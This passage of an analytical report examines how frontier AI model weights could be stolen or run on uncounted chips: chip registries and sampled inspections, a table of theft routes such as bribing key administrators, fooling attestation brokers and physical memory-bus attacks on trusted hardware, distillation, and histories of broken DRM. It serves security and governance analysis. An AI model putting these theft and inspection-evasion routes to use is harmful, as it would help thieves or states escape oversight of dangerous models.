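These are minimums, because the chips also need working memory for each conversation. AMD groups its MI455X chips in trays of four, and one tray would hold the one-terabyte model with 728 gigabytes to spare. Two ordinary eight-chip H100 servers would be enough. Nvidia's RTX 5090, a gaming card, has the same 32 gigabytes as the Ascend 910A, so the model would need at least 32 of them, or 16 if the weights were compressed to 4 bits each.

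The four AMD chips could not serve millions of people. If a model uses all its weights for every token, the chips have to read the full terabyte from memory each time. Together they can read about 93 terabytes a second, which limits a single conversation to about 93 tokens a second. They could handle many conversations at once, because one reading of the weights can serve several requests. That might be enough for a small group planning cyberattacks, but too little for a state that wanted to deploy the model across its economy.

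### How many chips it takes to train one

Training needs more memory too, but the main difference is the amount of computation. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter for every token of data, two in the forward pass and four in the backward pass. If the lab trains its trillion-parameter model on 20 tokens per parameter, the total is

6 × 10¹² × (2 × 10¹³) = 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations.

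If training uses 40 percent of an H100's 1.98 × 10¹⁵ operations a second, the lab would need about 17,500 H100s for 100 days. The MI455X is roughly ten times as fast, so the lab would need about 1,700 of them. Training the model in 100 days would take over a thousand times as many chips as running it if the lab used H100s, and nearly 600 times as many if it used MI455Xs.

The estimate is rough. A mixture-of-experts model needs less computation per token, but labs often train on more than 20 tokens per parameter and spend a lot of computation on experiments and later stages of training. Clusters can also be much larger than in this example. Google Cloud offers up to 9,600 TPU 8t chips in a single "superpod" and says more than a million TPUs can work together in one training cluster.

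Inspectors could spot the training cluster much more easily than the two servers that could run the finished model. An eight-chip H100 server draws about 10 kilowatts, so the cluster would use about 22 megawatts before cooling, roughly as much as a small town, and would need a large building and a substantial grid connection. The two servers would draw about 20 kilowatts and fit in the back room of an office.

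A census good enough to find secret training clusters could therefore miss a cluster large enough to run a stolen model. If inspectors accounted for 99.9 percent of a million H100s, 1,000 chips would be missing. Those chips would need almost five years to train the lab's model, which would probably be obsolete by then, but they could run 62 stolen copies of it today, at two servers per copy.

### Registering and retrofitting chips

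The 2025 flexHEG series is more cautious about abandoning registries than the 2024 memo is. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* accepts that a system could do without a registry if its devices were perfectly tamper-proof and could block every violation, and if no one was worried about other chips. It considers this very unlikely when states first rely on flexHEG.

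Under its proposal, an international body would begin with a census of existing chips, using chipmakers' sales records and any government registries. It would register data centres and chip factories as well as chips, and might also track some chipmaking machines. Inspectors would then make random visits to look for unregistered clusters at data centres and to check that no factory production line was secretly making AI chips without the flexHEG mechanism.

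The member states would also agree on a maximum size for clusters of non-flexHEG chips, and could lower it if inspections worked badly or small clusters became more dangerous. The four-chip tray shows how low the limit would have to be to stop people from running a leaked model. A limit of 1,000 H100s would seriously hinder training the example model but would not hinder running it.

The body could recall some of the registered chips and fit them with flexHEG parts. Petrie and Aarne suggest replacing a component that already handles the accelerator's data, such as its network controller, with a version that also enforces the rules. A new device could instead plug into a spare slot in the server and read the accelerator's memory. Nvidia's confidential mode currently blocks that access, so Nvidia might have to change the mode. Added parts are easier to disconnect than circuits inside the chip,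 so Petrie and Aarne would consider retrofitting an enclosure around the whole accelerator.

A firmware update like the one in ASCEND-CC would be faster. But it would leave chips with only the physical security they already had, and it would normally need the manufacturer's signature. A retrofit also depends on owners bringing in their chips, and an owner with something to hide could report a few as broken or lost. To make this harder, the flexHEG series proposes sending failed devices to a trusted facility for destruction.

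Building the mechanism into new accelerators would be more secure but slow. Petrie and Aarne estimate that chipmakers would need one to four years to add it to all leading designs. They allow another 2.7 to 3.9 years for older chips to become useless for frontier development, based on an analysis by the research institute Epoch AI, for a total of 3.7 to 7.9 years. If manufacturers started in December 2026, new chips would displace the old ones between mid-2030 and late 2034.

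Even that timetable applies only to training. An H100 that is too slow to help train a frontier model can still hold 80 gigabytes of weights, and thousands may be sold cheaply second-hand as data centres replace their older chips. The stock of chips that could run a leaked model will therefore take much longer to disappear. Larger models would need more of the old chips, but better compression could reduce the number.

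### Testing one device in a thousand

A registry cannot reveal whether a factory has secretly built weaknesses into the participating chips. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* proposes putting cameras and resident inspectors in the factories and having a party other than the manufacturer test the secure processors. Production lines would send processors to randomly chosen testing sites, and customers would receive randomly chosen devices, so a dishonest manufacturer could not send a bad batch to a particular buyer.

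As a last check, inspectors would take a random sample of finished devices, perhaps 1 in 1,000. They would set off the tamper response to see whether it worked, and photograph the insides of some chips in detail to compare them with the approved design. Each compromised device has a 0.999 chance of escaping the sample. If there are 1,000 compromised devices, the chance that the sample includes at least one is

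1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 63%.

The paper's figure of 63 percent is correct, but the paper mislabels the formula as the chance that no compromised device is sampled, which is 37 percent. The 63 percent figure also assumes that the tests always recognise a compromised device. Even detailed imaging might miss a well-hidden flaw, so the real chance of detection would be lower.

Sampling works much better against large schemes than small ones, though a single compromised device may be enough to release a model. The inspectors would have a 95 percent chance of sampling at least one compromised device if there were 3,000 of them, but a 0.4 percent chance if there were four. To raise that second chance to 95 percent, they would need to test 53 percent of all the devices produced, and testing the tamper response would destroy each device whose response worked.

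The same arithmetic applies to inspections of registered chips in data centres. Suppose an owner diverts 16 H100s to a hidden room, and inspectors ask to see a random 1 in 1,000 of all registered chips. The chance that they ask for a missing chip is 1.6 percent. Monthly inspections would raise it to about 17 percent over a year. If the owner diverted the 17,500 chips needed for training, a single inspection would almost certainly expose the diversion.

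FlexHEG devices could also record when they were switched off, and owners would have to explain the gaps, because someone might have tampered with a device during that time. Chips could report their approximate location, and sealed cameras could watch installed clusters. These measures would make it harder to move a registered chip unnoticed, but they would have no effect on a chip that was never registered.

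### Doubts about complete coverage

*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* expects a census to achieve very high coverage fairly easily, since a small number of multinational companies own most of the relevant chips and keep them in large data centres. It doubts that coverage could be complete, because governments might pressure companies to falsify their records and nobody could rule out a secret government data centre. Intelligence agencies would have to look for chips missing from the census, for example by studying satellite images of unexplained buildings or noticing when prominent AI researchers changed their behaviour.

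A country with its own chip industry could also start making accelerators without the mechanism. The firmware rules on existing devices could not prevent this, so the agreement would depend on continued negotiation and the threat of retaliation.

The paper argues that the uncounted chips would be too few to matter much, like other marginal sources such as gaming cards. It proposes exempting consumer cards as long as nobody stockpiles them. It argues that training a frontier model across thousands of home computers is unlikely ever to be practical, and that a large company buying gaming cards in bulk would soon attract attention. It also argues that more efficient training methods would not undermine the system, because developers with the most computing power could use them too and would stay ahead.

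These arguments are good for training but much less convincing for running a stolen model, because someone who already has the weights doesn't need to match the lab's computing power. The paper assumes that people with a few uncounted chips would be unlikely to get a powerful model, since flexHEG would protect the weights. The case for tolerating those chips therefore depends on the weights never leaking, because a single leak would make all of the chips useful for running the model.

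## What a thief can still do with an encrypted copy

Uncounted chips can run a locked model only if a readable copy of its weights leaks. Suppose a foreign intelligence agency wants the trillion-parameter model in the running example, and the lab is honest. The lab has encrypted the model, erased every plaintext copy it knows about and put the wrapping key *K* in an HSM. The broker sends the data key *D* only to attested accelerators.

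RAND's study of weight theft lists 38 attack methods in nine categories and reports that attackers have already used the vast majority of the methods. The table matches the agency's main routes to those categories. The lock closes a route if it leaves the thief with nothing usable, narrows it if the thief must now succeed at another step, and leaves it open if encryption makes no difference.

| Route | RAND's category | Effect of the lock | What the thief still needs |
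|---|---|---|---|
| Copying stored files or encrypted backups | Running unauthorised code; compromising credentials | Closes | A key |
| Finding a forgotten plaintext copy | Bypassing the security system | Leaves open | Nothing more |
| Keeping ciphertext until a key leaks | Any category that yields the files | Narrows | A leak while the model is still worth having |
| Tapping networks | Nontrivial access to data or networks | Closes, if every link is encrypted | An unencrypted link |
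| Bribing an administrator | Human intelligence | Narrows | Someone who can change the key policy |
| Taking the data key from the broker | Undermining the access control system | Narrows | A flaw in the broker, or false evidence that it accepts |
| Abusing approved software | Running unauthorised code; AI-specific attacks; supply chain | Narrows | A flaw or planted code inside the TEE |
| Stealing whole machines | Unauthorised physical access | Narrows | A way to open the chips |
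| Attacking the chip physically | Unauthorised physical access; supply chain | Narrows | Access, skill and cheap equipment |
| Training an imitation on the model's answers | AI-specific attacks | Leaves open | An account and computing power |

### Copied files and tapped cables

A thief who copies the ciphertext *C* and the wrapped key *B* from the data centre's disks can read neither. He can store them and wait, which security engineers call "harvest now, decrypt later". Pattern Labs and Anthropic list events that might eventually let him decrypt the files, including a break-in at the key service, a breakthrough in code-breaking and a quantum computer. If the lab wrapped *D* with an ordinary public key, *B* is the more likely target for a quantum computer, because the 256-bit AES protecting *C* should resist one much better.

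The lab can limit what a thief gains by waiting if it gives each version of the model its own *D* and *K* and destroys the old *K* when it retires a version. A thief who later breaks into the HSM then can't decrypt the old files. Pattern Labs and Anthropic also warn that weights are large enough to exceed a cipher's safe limits. AES-GCM, a common way of using AES, allows about 69 gigabytes per message, so the one-terabyte model needs at least 15 messages. Each needs a different starting value, because repeating one under the same key leaks information about the plaintext.

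The lock protects only the copies that the lab has encrypted. RAND lists exploiting extra, less secure copies of sensitive data as a separate attack method, and a lab accumulates many such copies during training and testing.

Network taps yield little if the protection covers every link. Storage traffic carries only ciphertext. The confidential mode of Nvidia's Blackwell chips also covers the links to and between accelerators, and Asad and Grunseid note that the GPU releases its session keys only after the attestation checks succeed. Without that mode, the weights cross the links unencrypted. Jain, Go and Mahajan (2026), in *CloakLM*, cite an earlier experiment, Hermes, in which an observer reconstructed a neural network exactly from such traffic. They also say that most models in service today run without this protection, and that a single unprotected machine in a group breaks the protection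 for the whole group.

### Administrators and the key broker

Most of the staff who could once have copied the model can now give a thief only ciphertext. To decrypt it, the thief has to reach the few people who can change the key policy. Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest that he might trick one of them, break into a workstation, find a leaked access token or recruit an insider.

Some invented numbers show how much this could help. Suppose 200 employees can read the plaintext, and the agency has a 0.5 percent chance of recruiting each one. If these chances are independent, it has a 63 percent chance of recruiting at least one. If instead only ten people can change the policy, and each change requires two of them, the chance of recruiting enough people falls to about 0.1 percent. An administrator who could change the policy alone would weaken this protection.

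The broker is an attractive target because it may handle the data keys of many models. Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest keeping the key service for especially risky models offline except when a server needs to load one of those models. If loading took ten minutes a day, an intruder could reach the service only 0.7 percent of the time.

A thief might also deceive the broker without breaking into it. SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) reports on research led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden into attested TLS, which adds attestation to the encryption protocol that web browsers use. The researchers tested seven ways of tying the attestation evidence to the connection, and none prevented attacks in which a client verified a genuine server but encrypted its data to a malicious one. The flaw affects products in use, including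 Meta's Private Processing for WhatsApp.

The Weight Custody Manifest may avoid this problem because it doesn't rely on the connection to protect *D*. The result is more worrying for designs that only require a secure channel, such as Nvidia's.

The thief can also exploit old software. Suppose the lab replaces a model server because of a security flaw, but nobody removes the old version's measurement from the broker's approved list. The thief can run the old version on a genuine machine, receive *D* and exploit the flaw. Pattern Labs and Anthropic call such attacks potentially devastating. The custodian can prevent them by removing old measurements promptly.

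### Approved software

Software inside the TEE has to handle plaintext, so a flaw there can expose the model even if the hardware works. RAND's list includes prompts that trigger code execution, which threaten any server that accepts requests from strangers. Limits on outgoing data would slow the theft of the weights but not of the key *D*, so the server should erase *D* as soon as it has loaded the model.

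The thief could instead plant a flaw before anyone approves the program. Pattern Labs and Anthropic call the computers that build the software a lucrative target, since malicious code inserted there becomes part of the measured program. They cite an example of poor practice from a 2016 conference talk, which showed that developers' tools for Intel's SGX were delivered over an unencrypted connection, so an attacker could have replaced them. Reproducible builds would expose code added on one party's build machine, but not code hidden in a compiler that all the parties use.

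### Stolen machines

A server that loses power also loses the contents of its working memory, including *D* and the decrypted weights. A thief who unplugs and steals one is left with expensive chips and a disk full of ciphertext. He could try to use the server to request *D* again, but once the data centre reports it missing, the custodian can tell the broker to refuse its requests.

A thief has a better chance by seizing a running machine, and RAND's list includes armed break-ins and military takeovers. Nvidia's chips don't encrypt their own memory, and Jain and colleagues warn that someone who probes the hardware may therefore be able to read the weights. They add that a deployed model stays unchanged in memory for long periods, so a thief can combine several partial captures.

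CloakLM, a partial remedy from Jain and colleagues, is software that shuffles and scatters the weights in memory so that a raw capture is hard to reassemble. It runs at close to normal speed and needs no new hardware. They describe the goal as "cost imposition, not secrecy". CloakLM doesn't protect against an attacker who controls the server's operating system.

### Physical attacks on trusted hardware

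In autumn 2025, researchers published three attacks on the TEEs in Intel and AMD server processors. All three used a cheap device fitted inside the server.

Battering RAM used a device costing about $50. The Hacker News (2025) reports that it let the attacker access protected data on Intel machines and insert backdoors on AMD ones. WireTap, by a different team, attacked Intel's SGX. Both worked only on servers with DDR4, an older type of memory.

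The third attack, TEE.fail, came from the WireTap team and worked on servers with current DDR5 memory. Earlier work had put the cost of the equipment for such an attack at about $170,000, but Chuang, Seto and colleagues built theirs for under $1,000 from parts that hobbyists can buy second-hand. They extracted attestation keys from Intel machines that Intel's own system rated as fully trusted and up to date.

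The attack also undermines GPU protection, although the team did not break into a GPU. SecurityWeek's *New Attack Targets DDR5 Memory to Steal Keys* explains that Nvidia's GPU protection relies on trust in the main processor's TEE. Chuang and colleagues presented a GPU attestation from a different computer as their own, and ran AI workloads with no TEE protection while passing Nvidia's checks. A key broker fooled in this way would send *D* to an unprotected machine.

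The chipmakers replied that their products were never meant to resist physical attack. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025), a security notice, says the research does not change its position that such attacks are out of scope. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) gives the same reason for planning no mitigations. Arm took the same position on Battering RAM. Excluding physical attacks may be reasonable for a cloud customer who trusts the provider's guards, but these processors do not meet RAND's first condition for using TEEs at SL4, which is protection against physical attack.

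A stronger attack followed in September 2026. In *DDRop*, De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues (2026) put the parts for their device at $159, excluding research and labour. The attacker needs one brief visit to the machine and control of its ordinary software, and can then work remotely. The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026) reports that the researchers read a protected machine's memory on an Intel server and made a machine they controlled pass attestation as a trusted one. AMD's protection is also vulnerable.

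De Meulemeester and colleagues suggest that a rogue technician could make the visit, someone could plant the device during shipping, or a government could compel access. A data centre that wanted to steal a model leased to it would already control the building and the software.

Some attacks don't require physical access to the machine. *Mior* (2026) describes a software-only attack on AMD's SEV-SNP that lets whoever controls the host computer read protected memory or forge valid attestation reports. The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026) covers a second attack, Skyfall, that also exposes data on AMD machines. If a firmware update fixes such a flaw, the broker can refuse machines that lack the update.

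### Checking who holds the machine

The flaws behind the physical attacks are harder to fix. Intel told Chuang and colleagues that it cannot change the memory encryption of existing processors with an update. Chuang and colleagues expect attacks of this kind to remain possible for the foreseeable future. In *TEE Anchor*, Sakurai (2026) also considers it unrealistic to wait for robust hardware fixes.

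Sakurai proposes checking who manages a machine. A trustworthy organisation signs the unique identity number of each of its processors, and the broker accepts only processors on that organisation's list. A stolen attestation key from another machine is then useless, because the chipmaker's certificate ties the key to the chip it came from. The check took about 5 milliseconds in Sakurai's tests. The organisation can also remove a machine from its list without waiting for the chipmaker to act.

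Intel and AMD have related schemes. Intel's Platform Ownership Endorsements do much the same, but only for Intel processors. AMD offers special attestation keys to cloud providers. Sakurai's version would be more practical for a custodian whose machines use processors from different manufacturers.

All these checks assume that the organisation guards its machines well. Sakurai explicitly excludes attackers who can reach them, so a bribed technician remains a threat. The checks are also of little use for a model leased to a customer the developer doesn't trust, because that customer would be the organisation vouching for the machines.

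Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* says that no existing facility can make full use of frontier AI while defending it against top-priority operations by the most capable states. Nevo, who was first author on RAND's study, wants the US government to build one, at a cost of tens of billions of dollars.

### Training an imitation

The agency could also open an account, ask the model questions, and train its own model on the answers to produce similar ones, a process called distillation. RAND lists this separately from model extraction, an attempt to recover the model itself through its normal interface. Encryption has no effect on either, because a model that serves customers has to give them readable answers.

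RAND estimates that generating a thousand tokens costs less than half a cent, so 10 billion tokens of answers would cost under $50,000 to produce, though the lab would charge customers more. The agency would also need a reasonably capable model to start from and computing power to train it. The imitation would probably be weaker than the original, especially at tasks the questions didn't cover. RAND's experts agreed that the feasibility of AI-specific attacks was very uncertain.

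The lab's main defences are to limit each customer's use and to look for suspicious patterns of questions. Confidential computing can make the second harder. If a service hides customers' prompts even from the model's developer, the developer can count tokens but cannot see that someone is systematically copying the model's abilities. The resulting copy would have new weights, so it would not appear in a regulator's ledger of keys.

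### One model on 20,000 devices

Every device that decrypts the same model gives the thief another chance. If each of *N* devices has a probability *q* of being opened, and the outcomes are independent, the chance that at least one is opened is

1 − (1 − *q*)^*N*.

Suppose the lab's model runs on 20,000 devices, and each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being opened during the model's useful life. Then

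1 − 0.9999²⁰⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 86%.

These inputs are illustrative, since nobody has measured *q* for a real fleet. But they show how quickly good security on each device becomes poor security for the model:

| Devices sharing the model | Chance that at least one is opened |
|---|---|
| 100 | 1% |
| 1,000 | 10% |
| 20,000 | 86% |
| 100,000 | Over 99.99% |

To keep the overall risk at 1 percent with 20,000 devices, the lab would need to reduce *q* to about 1 in 2 million, a 200-fold reduction. This problem is less severe for other kinds of lock. A burglar who opens the safe at one of a bank's 20,000 branches gets only the contents of that safe, while a thief who opens one accelerator may get the same model that all the others hold.

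The formula assumes that someone seriously attacks every device. A thief who could reach only 50 of them would have a 0.5 percent chance of success. Guarded data centres therefore help a great deal, and sending machines to thousands of customers is much riskier. The formula's assumption that devices fail independently is also doubtful, because a flaw in one chip design could open all 20,000 at once. In that case, reducing the number of devices would help less than using a better chip.

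A lab could make each server less valuable to a thief by splitting the model in two, encrypting each half with its own data key, and giving every server only one half. The thief would then need to open at least one server holding each half. If 10,000 servers held each half, the thief's chance of getting the whole model would fall from 86 to 40 percent on the same assumptions. In practice it would fall less, since a thief who has learned to open one server will probably find the next one easier.

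### The value of a stolen copy

A thief with plaintext can use the model at once. A thief with ciphertext has a gamble, whose value is roughly

*V* × *p* × *r*,

where *V* is what the plaintext would be worth to him today, *p* is the chance that he ever obtains it, and *r* is the share of its value that remains when he does.

For example, suppose *V* is $200 million, close to the reported training cost of Gemini Ultra. If the thief has a 5 percent chance of getting the key, and the weights will retain 35 percent of their value by then, the encrypted copy is worth $3.5 million to him. The lock has removed more than 98 percent of the value, but $3.5 million may still justify an attempt. RAND points out that states reuse their hacking tools, so one more operation may cost them far less than the tools cost to develop. A state might also value a frontier model at much more than its training cost.

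### How much a delay takes from the thief

The remaining share *r* depends on how the stolen model compares with the open-weight models the thief could use for free. Those models keep improving, and once one is as good as the stolen model, the thief has gained little from the theft.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures this gap on a common index of AI capability. For each open model, it counts the days since a publicly available proprietary model first reached the same score. On 3 December 2026, the best open model, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind. The gap had been 64 days when its weights were released a month earlier, and it grows daily until a better open model appears. Four other flagship open models, released between 2024 and December 2026, were between 71 and 175 days behind at release.

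On that date, a thief who decrypted a frontier model released 60 days earlier would have been 33 days ahead of the best free model. If the value of a lead is proportional to its length, the remaining lead would have been worth 35 percent of the original. The table shows the same calculation for other delays and estimates of the gap.

| Gap between frontier and open models | After 30 days | After 60 days | After 90 days | After 180 days |
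|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 days (Raschka, at Kimi K3.1 Pro's release) | 53% | 6% | 0% | 0% |
| 93 days (Raschka, 3 December 2026) | 68% | 35% | 3% | 0% |
| 4 months (Epoch AI) | 75% | 51% | 26% | 0% |
| 9 months (private tests) | 89% | 78% | 67% | 34% |

The four-month figure is Epoch AI's average for 2026, on its own index. The last row uses the midpoint of a range from *How far behind are open models?*, an earlier analysis of 17 benchmarks. It found open models 4 to 6 months behind on public tests but 8 to 10 months behind on private ones, whose questions developers cannot see. If private tests are the better guide to real ability, the thief loses much less from a delay than Raschka's figures suggest.

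Even so, waiting for a leak is usually a poor plan, because most models lose their advantage within a year, whereas stolen diplomatic cables can stay sensitive for decades. If a key has a 1 percent chance of leaking each month, the thief has a 70 percent chance of being able to read the file within ten years. But with a 93-day gap, nearly all of those leaks come too late, and the file is worth only about 1 percent of *V* when he steals it.

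A delay removes a smaller share of a thief's lead if the model is stolen before its release. Raschka notes that labs may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. If a lab held a finished model for 90 days before release, a thief who copied it on the first day would start with a lead of about 183 days, and a 60-day delay would leave two thirds of that lead.

The calculation also measures only the thief's advantage over people with free models. If the model can help someone attack a power grid, it will be just as able to do so a year later. A delay reduces this danger only if defenders use the time to fix the weaknesses the model could exploit.

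A thief with lasting access is the hardest to discourage. RAND says that most intrusions by advanced attackers continue for years before anyone discovers them. An agency that obtained the key to each new model within 30 days of its release would lose part of each model's value, but it would always have a model about two months ahead of the best free one.

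## How locks on films and games were broken

Since about 1996, film studios have sold encrypted films to people who own the device that decrypts them. This practice, called digital rights management (DRM), is the longest trial of the idea behind locked weights. Customers can copy the encrypted film freely but need a small key to watch it, and the player is supposed to use that key without revealing it. Once one person extracts a readable copy, anyone can play it without a key.

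The table gives the first well-documented public break of six such locks. Somebody may have broken any of them earlier and kept quiet.

| Lock | What it protected | Public break | Secret lost | How long it had held | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CSS | DVDs | October 1999 | Player keys | About 3 years | None |
| AACS | HD DVD and Blu-ray discs | December 2006 | Keys to single films, then players' keys | Under 8 months | New keys for later discs |
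| HDCP version 1 | Video on the cable to the screen | September 2010 | Master key | At least 9 years, with known weaknesses | Replacement by version 2 |
| PlayStation 3 | Which programs the console runs | December 2010 | Sony's signing key | 4 years | Partial |
| Widevine L3 | Streamed video, in software | January 2019 | Keys hidden in software | Unclear | Patches, which old phones did not get |
| AACS2 with Intel SGX | Ultra HD discs on PCs | 2023 | Attestation keys, then players' keys | 8 years at most | New keys for later discs |

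### DVDs and Blu-ray discs

Every licensed DVD player contained a player key. Each disc carried its disc key in 409 encrypted versions, so that any licensed player could decrypt one. If a player key leaked, factories could leave its version off new discs. This early form of revocation depended on only a few keys leaking.

The assumption failed because the cipher was weak. CSS keys were only 40 bits long, the most that US export rules then allowed. A free program called DeCSS appeared in October 1999. A month later Frank Stevenson, a programmer, published attacks that recovered a disc key in under 18 seconds on an ordinary PC and made it possible to derive every player key. The industry could not practically fix this, because new discs that left out all of those keys would not have played on any DVD player already sold.

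AACS, which reached shops in April 2006, used 128-bit AES, and attackers have not needed to break that cipher. Its designers expected attackers to extract keys from some players, so they gave each disc a renewable media key block, a table from which every unrevoked player can work out the disc's media key. Suppose the licensing body has arranged eight players in a binary tree and given each one the keys of the groups it belongs to. If someone extracts player 3's keys, new discs carry the media key encrypted three times, once for players 1 and 2, once for player 4, and once for players 5 to 8. Player 3 can decrypt none of these copies, and the other seven players work as before.

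The real scheme is more efficient, because one key can cover a whole group except a single branch. *SoK*, a study of Intel's SGX by van Schaik, Seto and colleagues, examined the version of the scheme used for Ultra HD discs and found that each copy of PowerDVD, a PC player program, received 253 keys. That fits a tree with 22 levels of branching (22 + 21 + … + 1 = 253), enough for about 4.2 million players.

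Attackers went after the keys instead of the cipher. A program that plays a disc on a PC must have the key somewhere in the PC's memory, and hobbyists found it there. An anonymous programmer released a decryption tool in December 2006, and unprotected films were circulating online by January. In February 2007 someone published a key that opened every AACS disc released up to then. The licensing body revoked the keys of two PC players in April, and their owners had to update the software to play new discs. A race followed:

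| Version of the key block | First discs | Broken | Time held |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18 April 2006 | 13 February 2007 | 301 days |
| 3 | 22 May 2007 | 17 May 2007 | None: broken 5 days before release |
| 7 | 6 April 2008 | 11 April 2008 | 5 days |
| 8 | 26 August 2008 | 26 August 2008 | None |
| 9 | About 3 September 2008 | 20 March 2009 | About 198 days |
| 12 | 9 October 2008 | 6 April 2009 | 179 days |

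The last two rows may overstate how long the lock held, since commercial copying programs could have opened those discs before anyone published the keys. According to the Chaos Computer Club's *Full AACSess*, a talk on the system's history, attackers regularly found new keys in places such as software updates and the PlayStation 3's firmware. Renewal worked as its designers intended, but it delayed attackers by at most a few months each time because the new keys went into the same kind of player.

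### One secret behind every device

HDCP encrypts video on its way from a player to a screen. Each device has its own keys, all derived from one master key. Cryptography Engineering's *A cryptanalysis of HDCP v2.1* (2012) recounts that researchers found weaknesses in version 1 in 2001, and that the leak of the master key in 2010 effectively defeated it. *Intel HDCP Crack, Stuxnet Worm Research Top Security News* (Prince, 2010) dates the first report of the leak to 14 September. Within days Intel, HDCP's developer, confirmed that the key was genuine and could authenticate a device, according to Dark Reading's *Intel Confirms HDCP Encryption Key Leak*.

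Revocation could not help, because anyone with the HDCP master key could create a new device identity whenever the industry blocked an old one. HDCP version 2 used standard encryption, but equipment built only for version 1 remained exposed. Piracy may not have followed immediately. In *Master HDCP Key Cracked*, Schneier (2010) quoted the view that using the key would require custom hardware, whereas DeCSS had needed only software.

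Locked weights have a similar weak point, the key a chipmaker uses to vouch for its accelerators. Someone who stole that key could create fake accelerators that pass attestation, and these fakes would not appear on a list of revoked chips.

The PlayStation 3, which Sony launched in November 2006, ran only programs that carried Sony's digital signature. In December 2010 a group called fail0verflow showed that anyone could calculate Sony's private signing key from signatures Sony had already published. Each signature satisfies

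*k* × *s* = *z* + *r* × *d*,

where *d* is the private key, *z* is a number computed from the program, and *r* and *s* make up the signature. The signer must choose a new random *k* each time, and Sony had reused it. As a toy example, let two signatures share *r* = 7, with *z* = 4 and *s* = 13 in one, and *z* = 10 and *s* = 15 in the other. Subtracting one equation from the other gives 2*k* = 6, so *k* is 3. Then 3 × 13 = 4 + 7*d*, and the private key *d* is 5. (Real signatures use remainders and much larger numbers.)

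Sony could change its later system software, but it could not replace the lowest-level start-up code in consoles it had already sold. Sony might have kept the key in a flawless HSM, with no seal broken and no export logged, and outsiders could still have calculated the key from the signatures. To rule this out, an inspector has to examine how a device generates its random numbers as well as where it stores its keys.

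### Streaming and online licences

Streaming services send the key over the internet each time, so they can refuse a device they no longer trust. Google's Widevine, the most common system, runs on more than 5 billion devices. Patat, Sabt and Fouque (2022), in *Exploring Widevine for Fun and Profit*, worked out its chain of keys:

1. The factory, or the Widevine software itself, gives the device a secret root key.
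2. The device uses the root key to obtain a private key of its own from a Widevine server.
3. When the user presses play, a licence server sends a session key that only this private key can open.
4. The session key protects the content key, which decrypts the film and comes with a time limit.

At Widevine's highest level, L1, all cryptography and video processing happen in a trusted execution environment. At L3, ordinary software handles both and hides the keys by scrambling its own code. Services normally send L3 devices only lower-resolution video, so they lose less if L3 is broken.

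L3 has failed repeatedly. Android Police's *Google's Widevine L3 DRM used by Netflix, Hulu and HBO* (2019) reported that David Buchanan, a security researcher, broke it in January 2019. Another researcher extracted a private key from the Windows version in 2020, and Patat and colleagues then recovered the root key of a Nexus 5 phone without unscrambling the code. Google patched the last two flaws. L1 has a better record, but a researcher named Zhao recovered the root key from the trusted hardware of a Pixel 4 phone.

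Patches reach only devices that still receive updates. The Nexus 5, which Google launched in 2013, was still on Widevine version 3.1.0 when the current version was 15. Google advises services to stop serving such phones. Patat, Sabt and Fouque tested ten streaming apps in *WideLeak* and found that six, including Netflix and Hulu, still sent Widevine-protected films to the Nexus 5. Three refused, and Amazon used its own system. A service that refuses old phones loses some paying customers. However, L3 devices share the content keys for a given film, so an attacker can choose the oldest phone that the service still accepts. A lab that kept unpatched accelerators on its approved list to avoid losing computing power would likewise be accepting weaker security.

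Microsoft's rival system, PlayReady, also has a software level and a hardware level. In 2025 an anonymous account published certificates for both levels on the code-sharing site GitHub, according to Red Hot Cyber's *PlayReady Certificate Leak Forces Microsoft to Step In to Protect Streaming* (2025).

An attacker may not need any keys. Roudot and Sabt (2026) showed that on desktop computers, Widevine passes decrypted sound and pictures to the browser without protection. They built a tool that captures this output at that point and saves the film as an ordinary file, with negligible loss of quality.

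### Ultra HD discs and Intel's SGX

The closest technical precedent for a key broker is the lock on Ultra HD Blu-ray discs, a format from 2015. To play such a disc on a PC, PowerDVD had to run inside SGX, Intel's trusted execution environment. The program attested to a server that it was running there, and the server then sent it the player's keys.

Van Schaik's team took an Intel processor that lacked the latest security updates and extracted its attestation key with a known attack. This let them forge an attestation, so the server sent player keys to a program running outside SGX. They used those keys to play a disc in VLC, a free video player, on a Linux machine without SGX. They judged the disc protocol to be well designed and blamed the failure on its dependence on SGX.

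The server could have refused, because the attestation correctly marked the processor as out of date. But the updates came from PC motherboard makers. Van Schaik and colleagues surveyed six of these companies and found that they took about 52 days after Intel disclosed a flaw to offer updates for half of their products. Owners then had to install the update themselves, and many probably never did. PowerDVD's maker chose to accept outdated machines instead of locking out its customers.

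The lock may not have held for eight years. Readers commenting on gHacks' *Intel's dropping of SGX prevents Ultra HD Blu-Ray playback on PCs* said that copying programs had never needed SGX. This is weak evidence that pirates had found another way around the lock much earlier.

The lock also stopped some honest customers from playing discs they had bought, because Intel removed SGX from its Core processors starting with the 11th generation and the discs would not play on newer PCs without it. A regime for locking model weights would depend on chipmakers in the same way, and would need a plan in case one of them dropped a feature it relied on.

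### Why revocation cannot recall a film

Suppose a player's keys leak in March, the licensing body finds out in April, and factories switch to a new key block in July. The leaked keys can't open discs pressed from July onwards, but they will always open earlier discs, because nobody can change the key block already on them. Copies of a film that someone has already decrypted play without keys, so the new key block doesn't affect them either.

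Online licensing can block a revoked device from getting keys to old films as well as new ones, because a server issues the keys. According to Microsoft, PlayReady licence servers download a list of revoked devices and deny them licences. This does not affect copies that have already been decrypted and saved.

The same limit applied to the Secret Network, a blockchain that promised private transactions and was worth about $150 million in 2022. All its machines shared one 32-byte secret, protected by SGX. Van Schaik's team joined the network with their own server and extracted the secret, which could decrypt every private transaction since the network's launch. The operators switched to a new secret, but this protected only later transactions. Similarly, if someone extracted a data key shared by thousands of accelerators, a lab could protect its next model with a new key but not the model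 it had lost.

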